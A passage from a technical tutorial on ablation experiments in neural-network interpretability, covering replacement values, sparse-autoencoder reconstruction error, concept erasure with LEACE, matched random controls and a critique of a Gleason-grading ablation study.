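The best replacement depends on what the ablation should imitate. The experimenter can use the mean or resample to find out what the network would predict without information about the feature. To find out what it would predict if the tumour lacked the feature, a better value is 2, the unit's activation on tumours without it. Using 2 also makes every call negative, but with a score the network really gives to such tumours. Zero imitates neither situation here, because the unit's activation is never zero.

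### Activations the network never met in training

A score of −5 is far below any score the intact network produces. In a deeper network, the layers after the ablated unit would receive an off-distribution input, unlike any in training, and their response may reveal little about how the network normally works.

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) measured how much damage the choice of replacement alone can cause. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. The networks they studied also have four extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and hold information about the whole image. The researchers replaced the registers in four ways and measured how well a linear classifier could then recognise everyday photographs from the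 network's output.

| Registers replaced by | Accuracy, DINOv2 with registers (%) | Accuracy, DINOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Their means | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Registers from other photographs | 67.8 | 62.0 |

For this task, DINOv3 needs plausible values in its registers but doesn't use what they record about the particular image. Accuracy falls by 36.6 points when the registers are zeroed, but it holds when they are replaced with the registers of a different photograph. The DINOv2 results are stronger evidence. In DINOv3, the three plausible replacements hardly changed the patch activations (the cosine with the originals was at least 0.998), so a large drop in accuracy was unlikely. In DINOv2, they changed the patches more, with cosines of about 0.95, and accuracy still held.

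Replacing a feature with a plausible value can still lower accuracy. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the token that summarises the whole image with its mean value, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes and the same as after zeroing. That token carries information about the particular image. If a tumour classifier uses an irregular border, it also relies on information about the particular image, so replacing the border feature should lower accuracy even when the replacement is plausible.

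Resampling can also produce off-distribution activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with two units whose natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Take the first unit's activation from an image at the far right of the circle and the second's from an image at the very top. Each value is natural by itself, but the combined point lies at a distance of

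$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, well outside the circle. Something similar can happen in a skin classifier when ragged edges and mixed colours usually occur together. If the experimenter replaces the edge unit's activation with one from a smooth mole and leaves the colour unit alone, the later layers receive a combination they rarely met in training.

Whether this matters depends on the later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activations by weights $W$, and the unnatural part $u$ of the change satisfies $Wu = 0$, then $W(a + u) = Wa$ and nothing after that layer is affected. According to Grant and colleagues, unnatural activations are harmful when they activate parts of the network that normally stay inactive. The prediction may then change as hypothesized, but through a computation the network doesn't use on real images. For three common methods,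 including reconstruction by an SAE, they found that altered activations lay further from natural ones than natural activations lie from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the results of those methods wrong. The comparison takes little compute, and an experimenter can run it on a tumour classifier before interpreting an ablation.

### Zero and the sparse autoencoder

Zero is usually a much milder replacement for an SAE feature, because such a feature is inactive on most inputs. In the half-size dictionaries that Li trained on DINOv2, an average of 76 of 3,072 features were active on a token, about 2.5%. Even in the densest setting, the average was 552 of 6,144, or 9%. The later layers have therefore processed many inputs on which the typical feature was zero, whereas the unit in the worked example is never at zero. Some ordinary units are also often zero, and a histogram of a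 unit's activations will show whether it is one of them.

The mean can be an odd replacement value for a sparse feature. Suppose a feature for cribriform glands has an activation of 5 on 2% of tiles and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, so mean ablation would add a weak signal for cribriform glands to the 98% of tiles where the feature was absent. Zero ablation can also create an unusual input for later layers, because on a tile full of cribriform glands, the features that normally accompany this one stay active, a combination the network may never have processed.

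There is a second choice to make with an SAE, because its reconstruction is imperfect. The original activations are the reconstruction plus an error:

$$a = \hat a + e$$

Subtracting $f_k d_k$ from $a$ removes the feature and keeps the error $e$. Mean ablation, as Guo and colleagues write it, also keeps $e$, and adds $(\bar f_k - f_k)\,d_k$ to the activations. If the experimenter instead sets the feature to zero, decodes the rest and passes the result on, the later layers receive $\hat a - f_k d_k$, without $e$. The SAEs that Li trained at layer 6 of DINOv2 left 10.5% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and those for SigLIP left 9.6%. Losing this much may make a classifier less accurate even when the experimenter removes no feature.

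*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a network that classifies aircraft into 70 families. The sparse autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variance, so its error was small, but Sharma still ran the classifier on the full reconstruction, with every feature left in, as a baseline. The effect of removing a feature was measured against this baseline rather than against the intact network.

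Keeping the error $e$ is the better default because it changes only one thing. But it can understate an effect. If the SAE captured cribriform glands incompletely, some of the information about them is in $e$ and remains after the ablation.

### Erasing a concept from all the units

When a clinical feature is spread over many units, training a linear probe for it and projecting out the probe's direction can fail to remove every trace of it from the layer. In the earlier example of the border and the brightness, let the first unit's activation be $g + b$ and the second's $g$, where $g$ is the brightness of the photograph and $b$ is 1 for an irregular border and 0 for a regular one. The probe's direction is the first unit minus the second. Projecting it out turns both activations into $g + b/2$, so both activations now depend on the border, when only the first did before.

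In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step. They train a probe, project out its directions, train a new probe on what remains, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they run the rest of the network on the cleaned activations and measure how much worse it does its task. In the two-unit example, the second round projects out the only direction left, which sets both units to zero and removes the brightness along with the border.

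Elazar and colleagues tested how well BERT, a language model with 768 activations per word in each layer, predicted words. The probes could detect grammatical properties from the activations, and the researchers erased one property at a time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as they had removed to erase the property.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
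|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1 | – |
| Grammatical role of a word | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The part-of-speech result is convincing, because random removal did far less damage. The result for phrase starts is also informative, because a probe could detect them with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing them did no harm. The table gives weak support for the paper's conclusion that grammatical roles are also important to the model, because removing any 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the erased roles and trained its last step to use them, accuracy rose only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other information as well.

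The method takes for granted, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, that one can cut out the target information surgically. *LEACE* (2023) comes closer to this with a method called least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: no linear probe can do better than a constant guess exactly when the mean activations are the same for images with the concept and images without it. LEACE makes these means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula can be written as

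$$a' = a - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two mean activations, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The fraction reads off how strongly the concept is present, much as a probe would, and LEACE then subtracts that multiple of $\delta$.

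In the two-unit example, if the two groups of photographs are equally bright on average, the fraction equals $b - \bar b$ and $\delta$ points along the first unit only. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | $g + b$ | $g$ |
| Projecting out the probe direction once | $g + b/2$ | $g + b/2$ |
| Projecting out probe directions repeatedly | 0 | 0 |
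| Projecting out the difference in means | 0 | $g$ |
| LEACE | $g + \bar b$ | $g$ |

Only LEACE removes the border while leaving the brightness in both units. Projecting out the difference in means also removes the border in one step, but it removes the first unit's brightness too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends either method over repeated probing because both are more targeted. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a concept's direction gives the same result as LEACE when the activations have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with each other. The example doesn't meet these conditions, because both units respond to brightness and their activations are therefore correlated.

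The difference in precision can change the conclusion. In a repeat of the part-of-speech test on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and repeated probing removed 360. With repeated probing, the damage was greatest at layer 6. With LEACE, it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, so the two methods give different answers about where the model uses the information. In a larger language model, LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older, cruder eraser. Random erasure left it at 0.69. Anyone using only the cruder eraser would have estimated the effect at more than twice its size.

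### Does erasure remove the concept and nothing else?

Even LEACE can fail on both counts, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) found with 19,237 chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, which is visible on the X-ray. The researchers used LEACE to erase the tube from a network's activations and then trained new classifiers on the edited activations.

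On the images used to fit the erasure, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. But on new images, nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The information had survived in a form that an overall linear check doesn't detect. A deep network is nonlinear too, so its later layers might still use what remains.

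The erasure also made diagnosis less accurate, reducing the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. If a pneumothorax raises a linear score by $d$ on average, images with a tube should average $0.77d$ more than the rest. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so it must lower the scores of images with a tube. Accuracy therefore fell most for treated cases, which have a tube. The AUROC for telling them from X-rays with neither pneumothorax nor tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while for untreated cases it fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

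The same would happen in a skin classifier if most melanomas in the collection had irregular borders and most moles did not. Erasing the border would also remove some of what else distinguishes melanomas, so the experimenter would overestimate how much the network relies on the border. He and colleagues avoid most of this damage by removing only the differences within each diagnosis. With that version, the linear AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.865, and the tube was about as detectable as after ordinary LEACE (0.767). For the skin classifier, this means erasing what distinguishes melanomas with an irregular border from melanomas without one, and likewise for moles. This method requires enough images in all four groups. Only about 170 of the X-rays had a tube but no pneumothorax, so the estimate for that group was imprecise.

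### Searching for the least harmful replacement

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) instead use the data to choose the replacement. They distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. It deletes information about the image, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the worked example, replacing the feature with zero removes the evidence for a positive call and also adds what amounts to very strong evidence against one.

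Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that keeps the network's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x;\,a = c),\ M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact network's prediction for image $x$, $M(x;\,a = c)$ is its prediction with the activation fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss.

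The optimal constant does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the image. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better than the optimum. Resampling uses a different constant each time, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for those constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage the other methods do must therefore come from spoofing.

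In the language model GPT-2, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, most of the damage was of this kind. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. The choice of method also changed which components seemed important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more careful replacement, which took activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, around 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

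Optimal ablation doesn't show which class a feature belongs to. Suppose the score in the worked example is converted to a probability by $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The intact network gives 0.95 to tumours with the feature and 0.27 to those without. With cross-entropy as the loss, the best constant gives every tumour the average of the two, 0.61, which corresponds to an activation of 2.73 and a score of 0.45. The network would again classify every tumour as positive. Any constant gives all the tumours in this example the same score, so recall falls to zero for one of the classes. The constant also has to be chosen using different images from those used to measure the effect, or the damage will look smaller than it is.

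### Reporting more than one replacement

The choice of replacement matters most when an experimenter replaces a large part of the network, as in a test of sufficiency. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes such a test on a transformer. The experimenters kept only the small set of components thought to produce a prediction and replaced the rest. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. The measured necessity of the same components varied little, at 81%, 74% and 75% respectively. Reporting only the result for zeros would have made the components look several times more sufficient than they did with means or resampling.

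An experimenter should report results for at least two replacements, chosen before seeing the results. For an ordinary unit, the mean and resampling are a reasonable pair, and zero can be added if the unit is often inactive. For an SAE feature, zero and resampling are more suitable, and the reconstruction error should be kept in both cases. The experimenter should also report the AUROC for each class alongside its recall, because a shift in the scores can make recall collapse for the wrong class.

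A conclusion that changes with the replacement is unsettled. Suppose removing the margin feature from the brain tumour network lowered glioma recall by 58 points when the feature was replaced with zeros, but by only 4 when it was replaced with activations from other scans. The larger drop could come entirely from the disruption that zeros cause, as with the registers, so the experimenter couldn't claim that the network relies on the margin. If the drops were 58 and 51 points, with a similar loss of AUROC, the choice of replacement would no longer be a likely explanation for them.

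## Controls and measurement, with a prostate cancer example

Suppose removing the margin feature lowers glioma recall by about the same amount whichever replacement the experimenter uses. The drop may still have little to do with the margin, because removing any equally active feature might have lowered recall as much. To find out, the experimenter has to remove other features and compare the results.

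### Matched random removal

In a matched random removal, the experimenter removes randomly chosen other learned features, equal in number and activity to the ones under test, and measures the same outcome. Repeating this with many random sets gives the range of effects to expect from a removal of that size. The features under test count as special only if removing them has an effect clearly outside that range.

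Activity covers both how often a feature is active and how strongly. If an SAE feature is inactive on a tile, removing it changes nothing there. If it is active, removing it shifts the network's activations by an amount that depends on its strength. For a set $S$ of features, the size of the shift on one tile is

$$r_S = \Big\lVert \sum_{k \in S} f_k\, d_k \Big\rVert$$

where $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $d_k$ its direction. In a fair control, $r_S$ is about as large as it is for the features under test, on the same tiles.

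Matching only the number of features isn't enough, because a few features can do far more damage than the rest. In the language models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 1% of the features that were ever active accounted for 2 to 66 times their share of the total ablation effect. If the same were true of a pathology SAE, a random set of 16 features would contain at least one of these about 15% of the time. Their large effects may be poor evidence of what they respond to. Other tests in the study suggest that SAE features partly cancel one another, so removing one leaves others' contributions unbalanced.

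### Effects on the other classes

Off-target effects are changes in outputs that the removed feature should not influence. The brain tumour example measured specificity by subtracting the largest effect on another class. Some researchers use a ratio instead, which has several pitfalls.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a network that processes the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov labelled each learned feature with a biological function shared by the genes on which it was most active. For 50 features, the experiment then set the feature to zero and compared the mean change in the output for genes with that function to the mean change for all other genes:

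$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{|\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}|}$$

The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had ratios above 2. In a second network, scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature had a ratio above 2. The ratios may be lower in scGPT because the experiment gave it the same placeholder value for every gene's activity.

A ratio becomes very large when the off-target change is close to zero. The highest ratio, 114.5, came from a feature whose removal changed the target output by −0.208 and the rest by 0.002. Removing another feature changed the target output by −2.799, about 13 times as much, but its ratio was only 7.6 because the rest also changed by −0.367. The off-target change is also an average, so rises and falls can cancel out. If a removal raised a tumour classifier's meningioma score and lowered its pituitary score by the same amount, the average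 would show no off-target effect, so it is better to report each class separately.

A high ratio also comes partly from the method. The labels came from the genes on which each feature was most active, and zeroing a feature has no direct effect where it was already zero, so removing almost any feature would affect those genes more than others. Kendiukhov reports no random removals, which could have shown how large a ratio to expect from other features active on the same genes. Similarly, if an SAE feature is active almost only on gliomas, removing it can hardly harm the classification of meningiomas. The experimenter should compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing other features active mostly on gliomas.

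### The intact baseline

The experimenter measures the effect of a removal by comparing the altered network with the intact one, so both must run on the same images with the same thresholds. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, say that the two runs should differ only in whether the feature is present. If one run uses an SAE's reconstruction, the other must too.

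Some experimenters count only the images that the intact network classified correctly. Accuracy then starts at 100% and cannot rise, which can make a harmless removal look harmful. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 scans correctly, and a removal turns 10 correct answers into errors and 10 errors into correct answers. Accuracy over all the scans is still 80%, but accuracy on the 80 scans that were originally correct falls to 87.5%. Experimenters who select images this way have to evaluate the random removals on the same images.

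### Resampling patients

Because the tiles of a slide have so much in common, a removal that affects one of them will probably affect the others too. Treating the tiles as independent observations therefore makes the measured effect seem more certain than it is. With $m$ tiles per patient, the variance of an average grows by the factor

$$1 + (m - 1)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between tiles of the same patient. Take 50 patients with 200 tiles each and a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 60.7, so the 10,000 tiles carry about as much information as 165 independent ones. If the network recognises 80% of the tiles, the usual formula for independent observations gives a 95% interval of ±0.8 percentage points. The correct interval is about ±6 points.

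A bootstrap handles this without an estimate of $\rho$. The experimenter draws 50 patients at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the tiles from each patient drawn. The experimenter then computes recall for the intact and the ablated network on this sample, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this about 2,000 times with a new sample each time. The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences. Both networks must use the same sample, because a difficult patient tends to lower recall for both, and subtraction removes much of that variation.

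### Naming features from pathologists' outlines

The Gleason grading experiment by Zafeiriou and colleagues includes several of these controls. Their system passes squares of tissue about 128 micrometres wide through UNI2-h, a large network pre-trained on pathology slides. It then averages neighbouring outputs to produce 16 tokens per square, each with 1,536 activations and covering an area about 32 micrometres wide. An SAE encodes each token with 2,048 learned features, about 48 of which are active at a time. The researchers first trained this SAE on 4,048 biopsy slides from PANDA, a public collection, without using grades or outlines.

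They then trained it further so that some of its features would match shapes that pathologists recognise. They used 812 small tissue samples, on each of which three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of growth. For each kind, an added layer predicted from the code what share of the three readers had marked a given token. Each feature reached this layer through a gate that training could open or close. The loss was

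$$L = E_{\text{samples}} + E_{\text{biopsies}} + 4\,E_{\text{labels}} + 3\,g$$

The first two terms are the SAE's reconstruction errors on the outlined samples and on the biopsies. $E_{\text{labels}}$ is the error in predicting the readers' marks, and $g$ is the expected share of gates left open, so training keeps a gate open only if its feature helps enough with the prediction. A feature was named after a growth pattern if its gate for that pattern ended above 0.5. Three growth patterns, including glomeruloid glands, had too few marked tokens for reliable results. The other six gave 69 named features, some with more than one name.

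The grading network consists of five U-Nets, a type of network that produces an output for every position in an image. It receives all 2,048 features, including the 1,979 without names. For each token, it gives separate probabilities for benign glands, connective tissue and Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. It assigns the token every class whose probability exceeds a threshold chosen on separate slides. It was trained on the code, not on reconstructed activations, so its output on the full code is the correct baseline.

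On 506 test slides, the intact network reached a Dice score of 0.742 for pattern 3, 0.794 for pattern 4 and 0.617 for pattern 5. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined size. These scores are high enough to make an ablation worthwhile, though the network is weakest on pattern 5.

### Effects of removing the named features

Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features of one pattern to zero and counted how many tokens the network still assigned to that pattern. On 100 of the slides, they repeated these removals and also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern. Each random set had the same number of features as the named set and a similar activation frequency.

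| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls, 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For every pattern, the named set had a larger effect than any random set. One random removal would not have been enough for comparison, because one of the random sets raised pattern 5 calls by almost a third. An experimenter who had drawn only that set could have mistaken an ordinary fluctuation for a finding.

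The removal results have no confidence intervals. For other results on PANDA, the researchers computed intervals by resampling slides, but these intervals are too narrow if several slides came from the same patient. They resampled patients only for a separate collection of 339 biopsies from 185 people, and they report no removal results for that collection. The pattern 4 effect differs by 5.7 percentage points between the 100 slides and the full 506, which suggests a noticeable margin of error even though the two groups overlap.

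Removing the features for well-formed glands raised pattern 4 calls by 52% and pattern 5 calls by 19%. The network gives each pattern its own probability, so a lower value for pattern 3 does not automatically raise the others. The network seems to have learned to treat these features as evidence against the higher patterns. General damage is an unlikely explanation for the loss of pattern 3 calls, since it would probably have reduced calls of the other patterns too. The comparison is incomplete without knowing how removing the pattern 4 and pattern 5 features affects the remaining patterns.

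The researchers also removed the features for each kind of growth separately:

| Features removed | Number | Features most specific to this growth | Calls lost for the corresponding pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 16 | 97.6% of pattern 3 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 20 | 32% of pattern 4 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 10 | 33% of pattern 4 |
| Cords | 15 | 14 | 69% of pattern 5 |
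| Solid groups | 12 | 3 | 81% of pattern 5 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 1 | 65% of pattern 5 |

The researchers judged how specific a feature was by measuring how much more often the readers had marked a given growth where the feature was active, giving more weight to stronger activations.

Ablating the two pattern 4 sets separately removed 32% and 33% of the calls, but ablating them together removed only 48.7%. One reason is that 7 of the 34 different features belong to both sets. Even without shared features, the two losses would not necessarily add up, because some tokens may need both kinds of evidence to reach the threshold and would be lost when either set was removed. One therefore can't say that cribriform glands account for 32% of the network's pattern 4 calls and poorly formed glands for another 33%.

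The comedonecrosis result is harder to interpret. The comedonecrosis set shares most of its 5 features with the cord set, and only one of the five is most specific to comedonecrosis. The sets overlap because cords and comedonecrosis often occurred together in the readers' outlines. Removing only these 5 features eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls, but given the overlap, this may not show that the network depends heavily on dead tissue in the middle of tumour nests. Removing the cord features had a similar effect, a loss of 69%. An experimenter could separate the two better by removing only the features unique to one set and comparing the effect on cords without dead tissue with the effect on comedonecrosis.

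### What 20 random sets can establish

If the named features were no different from the random sets, each of the 21 sets would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The chance that the named set comes first is then 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the smallest p-value that 20 random sets can give. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general formula:

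$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is the number whose effect is at least as large as the tested set's. A common mistake is to use $b/m$, which would give a p-value of zero in this experiment.

The difference matters when someone tests many features. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero from the incorrect formula, and correcting for multiple tests could not remove them. If an experimenter tested each of the 2,048 features in the Gleason SAE against 20 random features, about 98 would rank above all 20 by chance.

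The Gleason experiment tests only three patterns. With the usual correction for three tests, each result needs a p-value of at most 0.0167, which requires at least 59 random sets. The experiment used fewer, so none of the three results can pass this threshold, however large the effect.

But the p-value depends only on rank, so it understates the evidence. If the random effects follow a bell curve, the range of 20 values is typically about 3.7 standard deviations. If we estimate the standard deviation this way, the effects of the named sets lie about 18, 10 and 8 standard deviations from the middle of the random range for patterns 3, 4 and 5. These figures are rough, but they make luck in the choice of random features an implausible explanation for the difference. They don't show how the effects would vary in other patients, because every removal used the same 100 slides.

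A trivial effect can have a very small p-value. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word in language models and measured the change in that word's score. The score fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of network, SAE and layer, after correction for the number of tests. Yet for nouns other than names, the largest group of features, the average fall was only 0.063, and 13% of the features changed the score by more than 0.1. Experimenters should report the size of an effect and its interval with any p-value.

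### Did the random sets remove as much?

In their abstract, Zafeiriou and colleagues describe the random sets as matched for activity, but they matched only the frequency of activation. The 69 named features make up 3.4% of the code but account for 42% of the total activation on a typical tumour token, compared with 12% on other tissue. The researchers don't report this share for the random sets.

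Features with the same overall frequency can differ greatly in how active they are on tumour tissue. Suppose tumour makes up a fifth of all tokens, and a named feature is active on 10% of all tokens, all of them tumour. The feature is then active on half of the tumour tokens. An unnamed feature that is active on 10% of all tokens, but spread evenly over the slide, is active on only a tenth of the tumour tokens. Removing the unnamed feature therefore changes the input on tumour tokens one fifth as often as removing the named one. If the unnamed feature is also half as strong when active, removing it takes away only a tenth as much activation from those tokens.

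Judging from the reported figures, the random sets probably removed considerably less activation than the named ones, which may explain part of the difference in effect. All 1,979 unnamed features together carry about 58% of the activation on a typical tumour token, so 34 average ones carry about 1%. Features matched on frequency are probably more active than average, but they would need to be exceptionally active to carry tens of percent.

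How much that weakens the result depends on what larger random removals would do. Removing the random sets moved the calls in both directions, so removing more might widen the range without shifting it downwards. For pattern 3, the range would have to be about ten times as wide to include a loss of 98%. The pattern 3 result would therefore probably hold with better matching, but the pattern 4 result is less secure.

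An experimenter could settle this by adding unnamed features to each random set until removing it takes as much activation from tumour tokens as removing the named set does. The experimenter could also weaken the named features instead of removing them. If the named set carries 35% of the activation and the random sets 5%, reducing each named feature by one seventh would change the input by about as much as a random removal. If the calls still fell more than after the random removals, the amount removed could not explain the difference.

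### Matching strength as well as frequency

The language-model experiment by Hoang and colleagues uses stricter matching. They studied how the model Gemma-2-2B solves tasks from examples in its prompt, such as copying a sequence of words or completing rules about invented creatures. They used three SAE designs (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with about 65,000 features. For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, consistently across different groups of prompts.

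They then removed each selected set at the last position of the prompt, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. As a control, they removed 20 other sets of the same size, whose features had a similar activation frequency and a similar average strength. All the examples were ones that the intact model had answered correctly. Four of the 12 combinations of task and SAE show the range of results:

| Task and SAE | Features removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%), mean ± standard deviation |
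|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence, ReLU | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 ± 0.4 |
| Linking words to labels, ReLU | 25 | 76.5 | 93.4 ± 4.0 |
| Linking words to labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 ± 4.0 |
| Completing invented rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 ± 4.6 |

In all 12 combinations, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than the random removals did on average. The random removals still lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.9 percentage points, though some of that loss may come from counting only examples that were correct before the removal. On copying with the ReLU SAE, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and random removals lowered it by 1.7. Without a control, one might have attributed the whole 4.3-point loss to the selected features.

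The p-values that Hoang and colleagues give for the random removals compare those removals with the intact model's 100%, since only that comparison reproduces the p-values from the published means and standard deviations. They therefore show that random removals do some damage, but they don't test whether removing the selected features does more.

The published figures still allow the selected removal to be compared with each of the 20 random ones. In any set of 20 numbers, none can be more than about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy after removing the selected features is further than that below the random mean, so it must be lower than after every random removal. In the remaining case, the ReLU SAE on linking words to labels, it is 4.2 standard deviations below, so removing the selected features almost certainly reduced accuracy the most there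 too.

The same matching would improve the Gleason experiment if the experimenter measured frequency and strength on the tumour tokens whose calls are counted. A further control would use unnamed features that are about as closely associated with pattern 4 as the named ones. Features selected for their association with a pattern will usually affect calls of that pattern more than randomly chosen features do, even if they respond to something other than the shape of the glands.

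### Features shaped by the labels

The further training on pathologists' outlines limits what we can conclude about UNI2-h from the Gleason result. The loss rewarded features that predicted the outlines, so the outlines helped determine which patterns the SAE's features would respond to. UNI2-h's activations must have contained information about the glands, or the SAE could not have recovered it. But the experiment doesn't show that UNI2-h had organised this information into separate features for cribriform glands or cords without the labels.

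The result applies to the grading network that received this code. That network could have relied mainly on the unnamed features, so its reliance on the named ones is a real finding. A grading network that uses UNI2-h's activations directly may not rely on the named features in the same way. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained such a network, and it was slightly more accurate on the PANDA slides than an equivalent network using the code (average Dice scores of 0.742 and 0.728). They did not repeat the removal on this network, but an experimenter could do so by removing the same features' directions from its input.

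The removals also used only one version of the named features. The researchers repeated the further training seven times, three of them with independently trained SAEs, and found that five of the six kinds of growth remained about as easy to locate. To find out whether the grading network would rely on each new version to the same extent, an experimenter would still need to train a grading network on each one and repeat the removals.

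### Calls, probabilities, AUROC or a confusion table

The number of calls is easy to understand, but it depends on the threshold. If the threshold for pattern 4 is 0.5, a removal that lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.45 on every token eliminates all the calls, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 eliminates none, although the change is four times as large. The average change in probability on tissue of each pattern doesn't depend on the threshold. In one region that pathologists had outlined as cribriform, removing the cribriform features lowered the pattern 4 probability by 0.61.

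The count of calls also includes errors. If the network misses as many pattern 5 tokens as it wrongly labels pattern 5, a Dice score of 0.617 means that about 38% of its pattern 5 calls were wrong before any removal. The 89.9% fall in calls therefore doesn't measure the fall in correctly recognised tissue.

A confusion table shows how the network labels tissue of each true class. The figures below are invented, but they produce nearly the same changes as removing well-formed glands. They assume 1,000 tokens of each pattern and one label per token.

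| True pattern | Network | Labelled 3 | Labelled 4 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intact | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | Ablated | 21 | 552 | 427 |
| 4 | Intact | 70 | 850 | 80 |
| 4 | Ablated | 2 | 862 | 136 |

Pattern 3 calls fall 98%, from 970 to 23, and pattern 4 calls rise 52%, from 930 to 1,414. The table shows that nearly all the additional pattern 4 calls come from pattern 3 tissue, while recall for pattern 4 hardly changes. If they had come from benign glands, the total number of calls could have been the same, but the network would have made a different mistake. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that the network assigns tissue to a higher pattern once the pattern 3 evidence is gone. That is plausible, but only a confusion table could confirm it.

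The confusion table should therefore be the main result, with an interval for the change in each class's recall. The AUROC for each class is a useful addition. If a random removal raised pattern 5 calls by 31% but left the AUROC unchanged, it would have made the network more likely to call pattern 5 but no worse at distinguishing it from other tissue. The average change in probability shows how far the removal moved the network's output, including on tokens whose probability did not cross the threshold.

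If the claim is about diagnosis, the experimenter also has to report the grade of the whole slide, which can stay the same after a large loss of calls. In one biopsy from the study, the network found 10,473 tokens of pattern 5 and 1,530 of pattern 4. The more extensive pattern comes first in the Gleason score, so the score was 5 + 4, in Grade Group 5, the highest. If a removal eliminated 90% of the pattern 5 tokens, about 1,050 would remain. Pattern 4 would then be more extensive and the score would change to 4 + 5, but the biopsy would still be in Grade Group 5.

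## Removing the feature from the input

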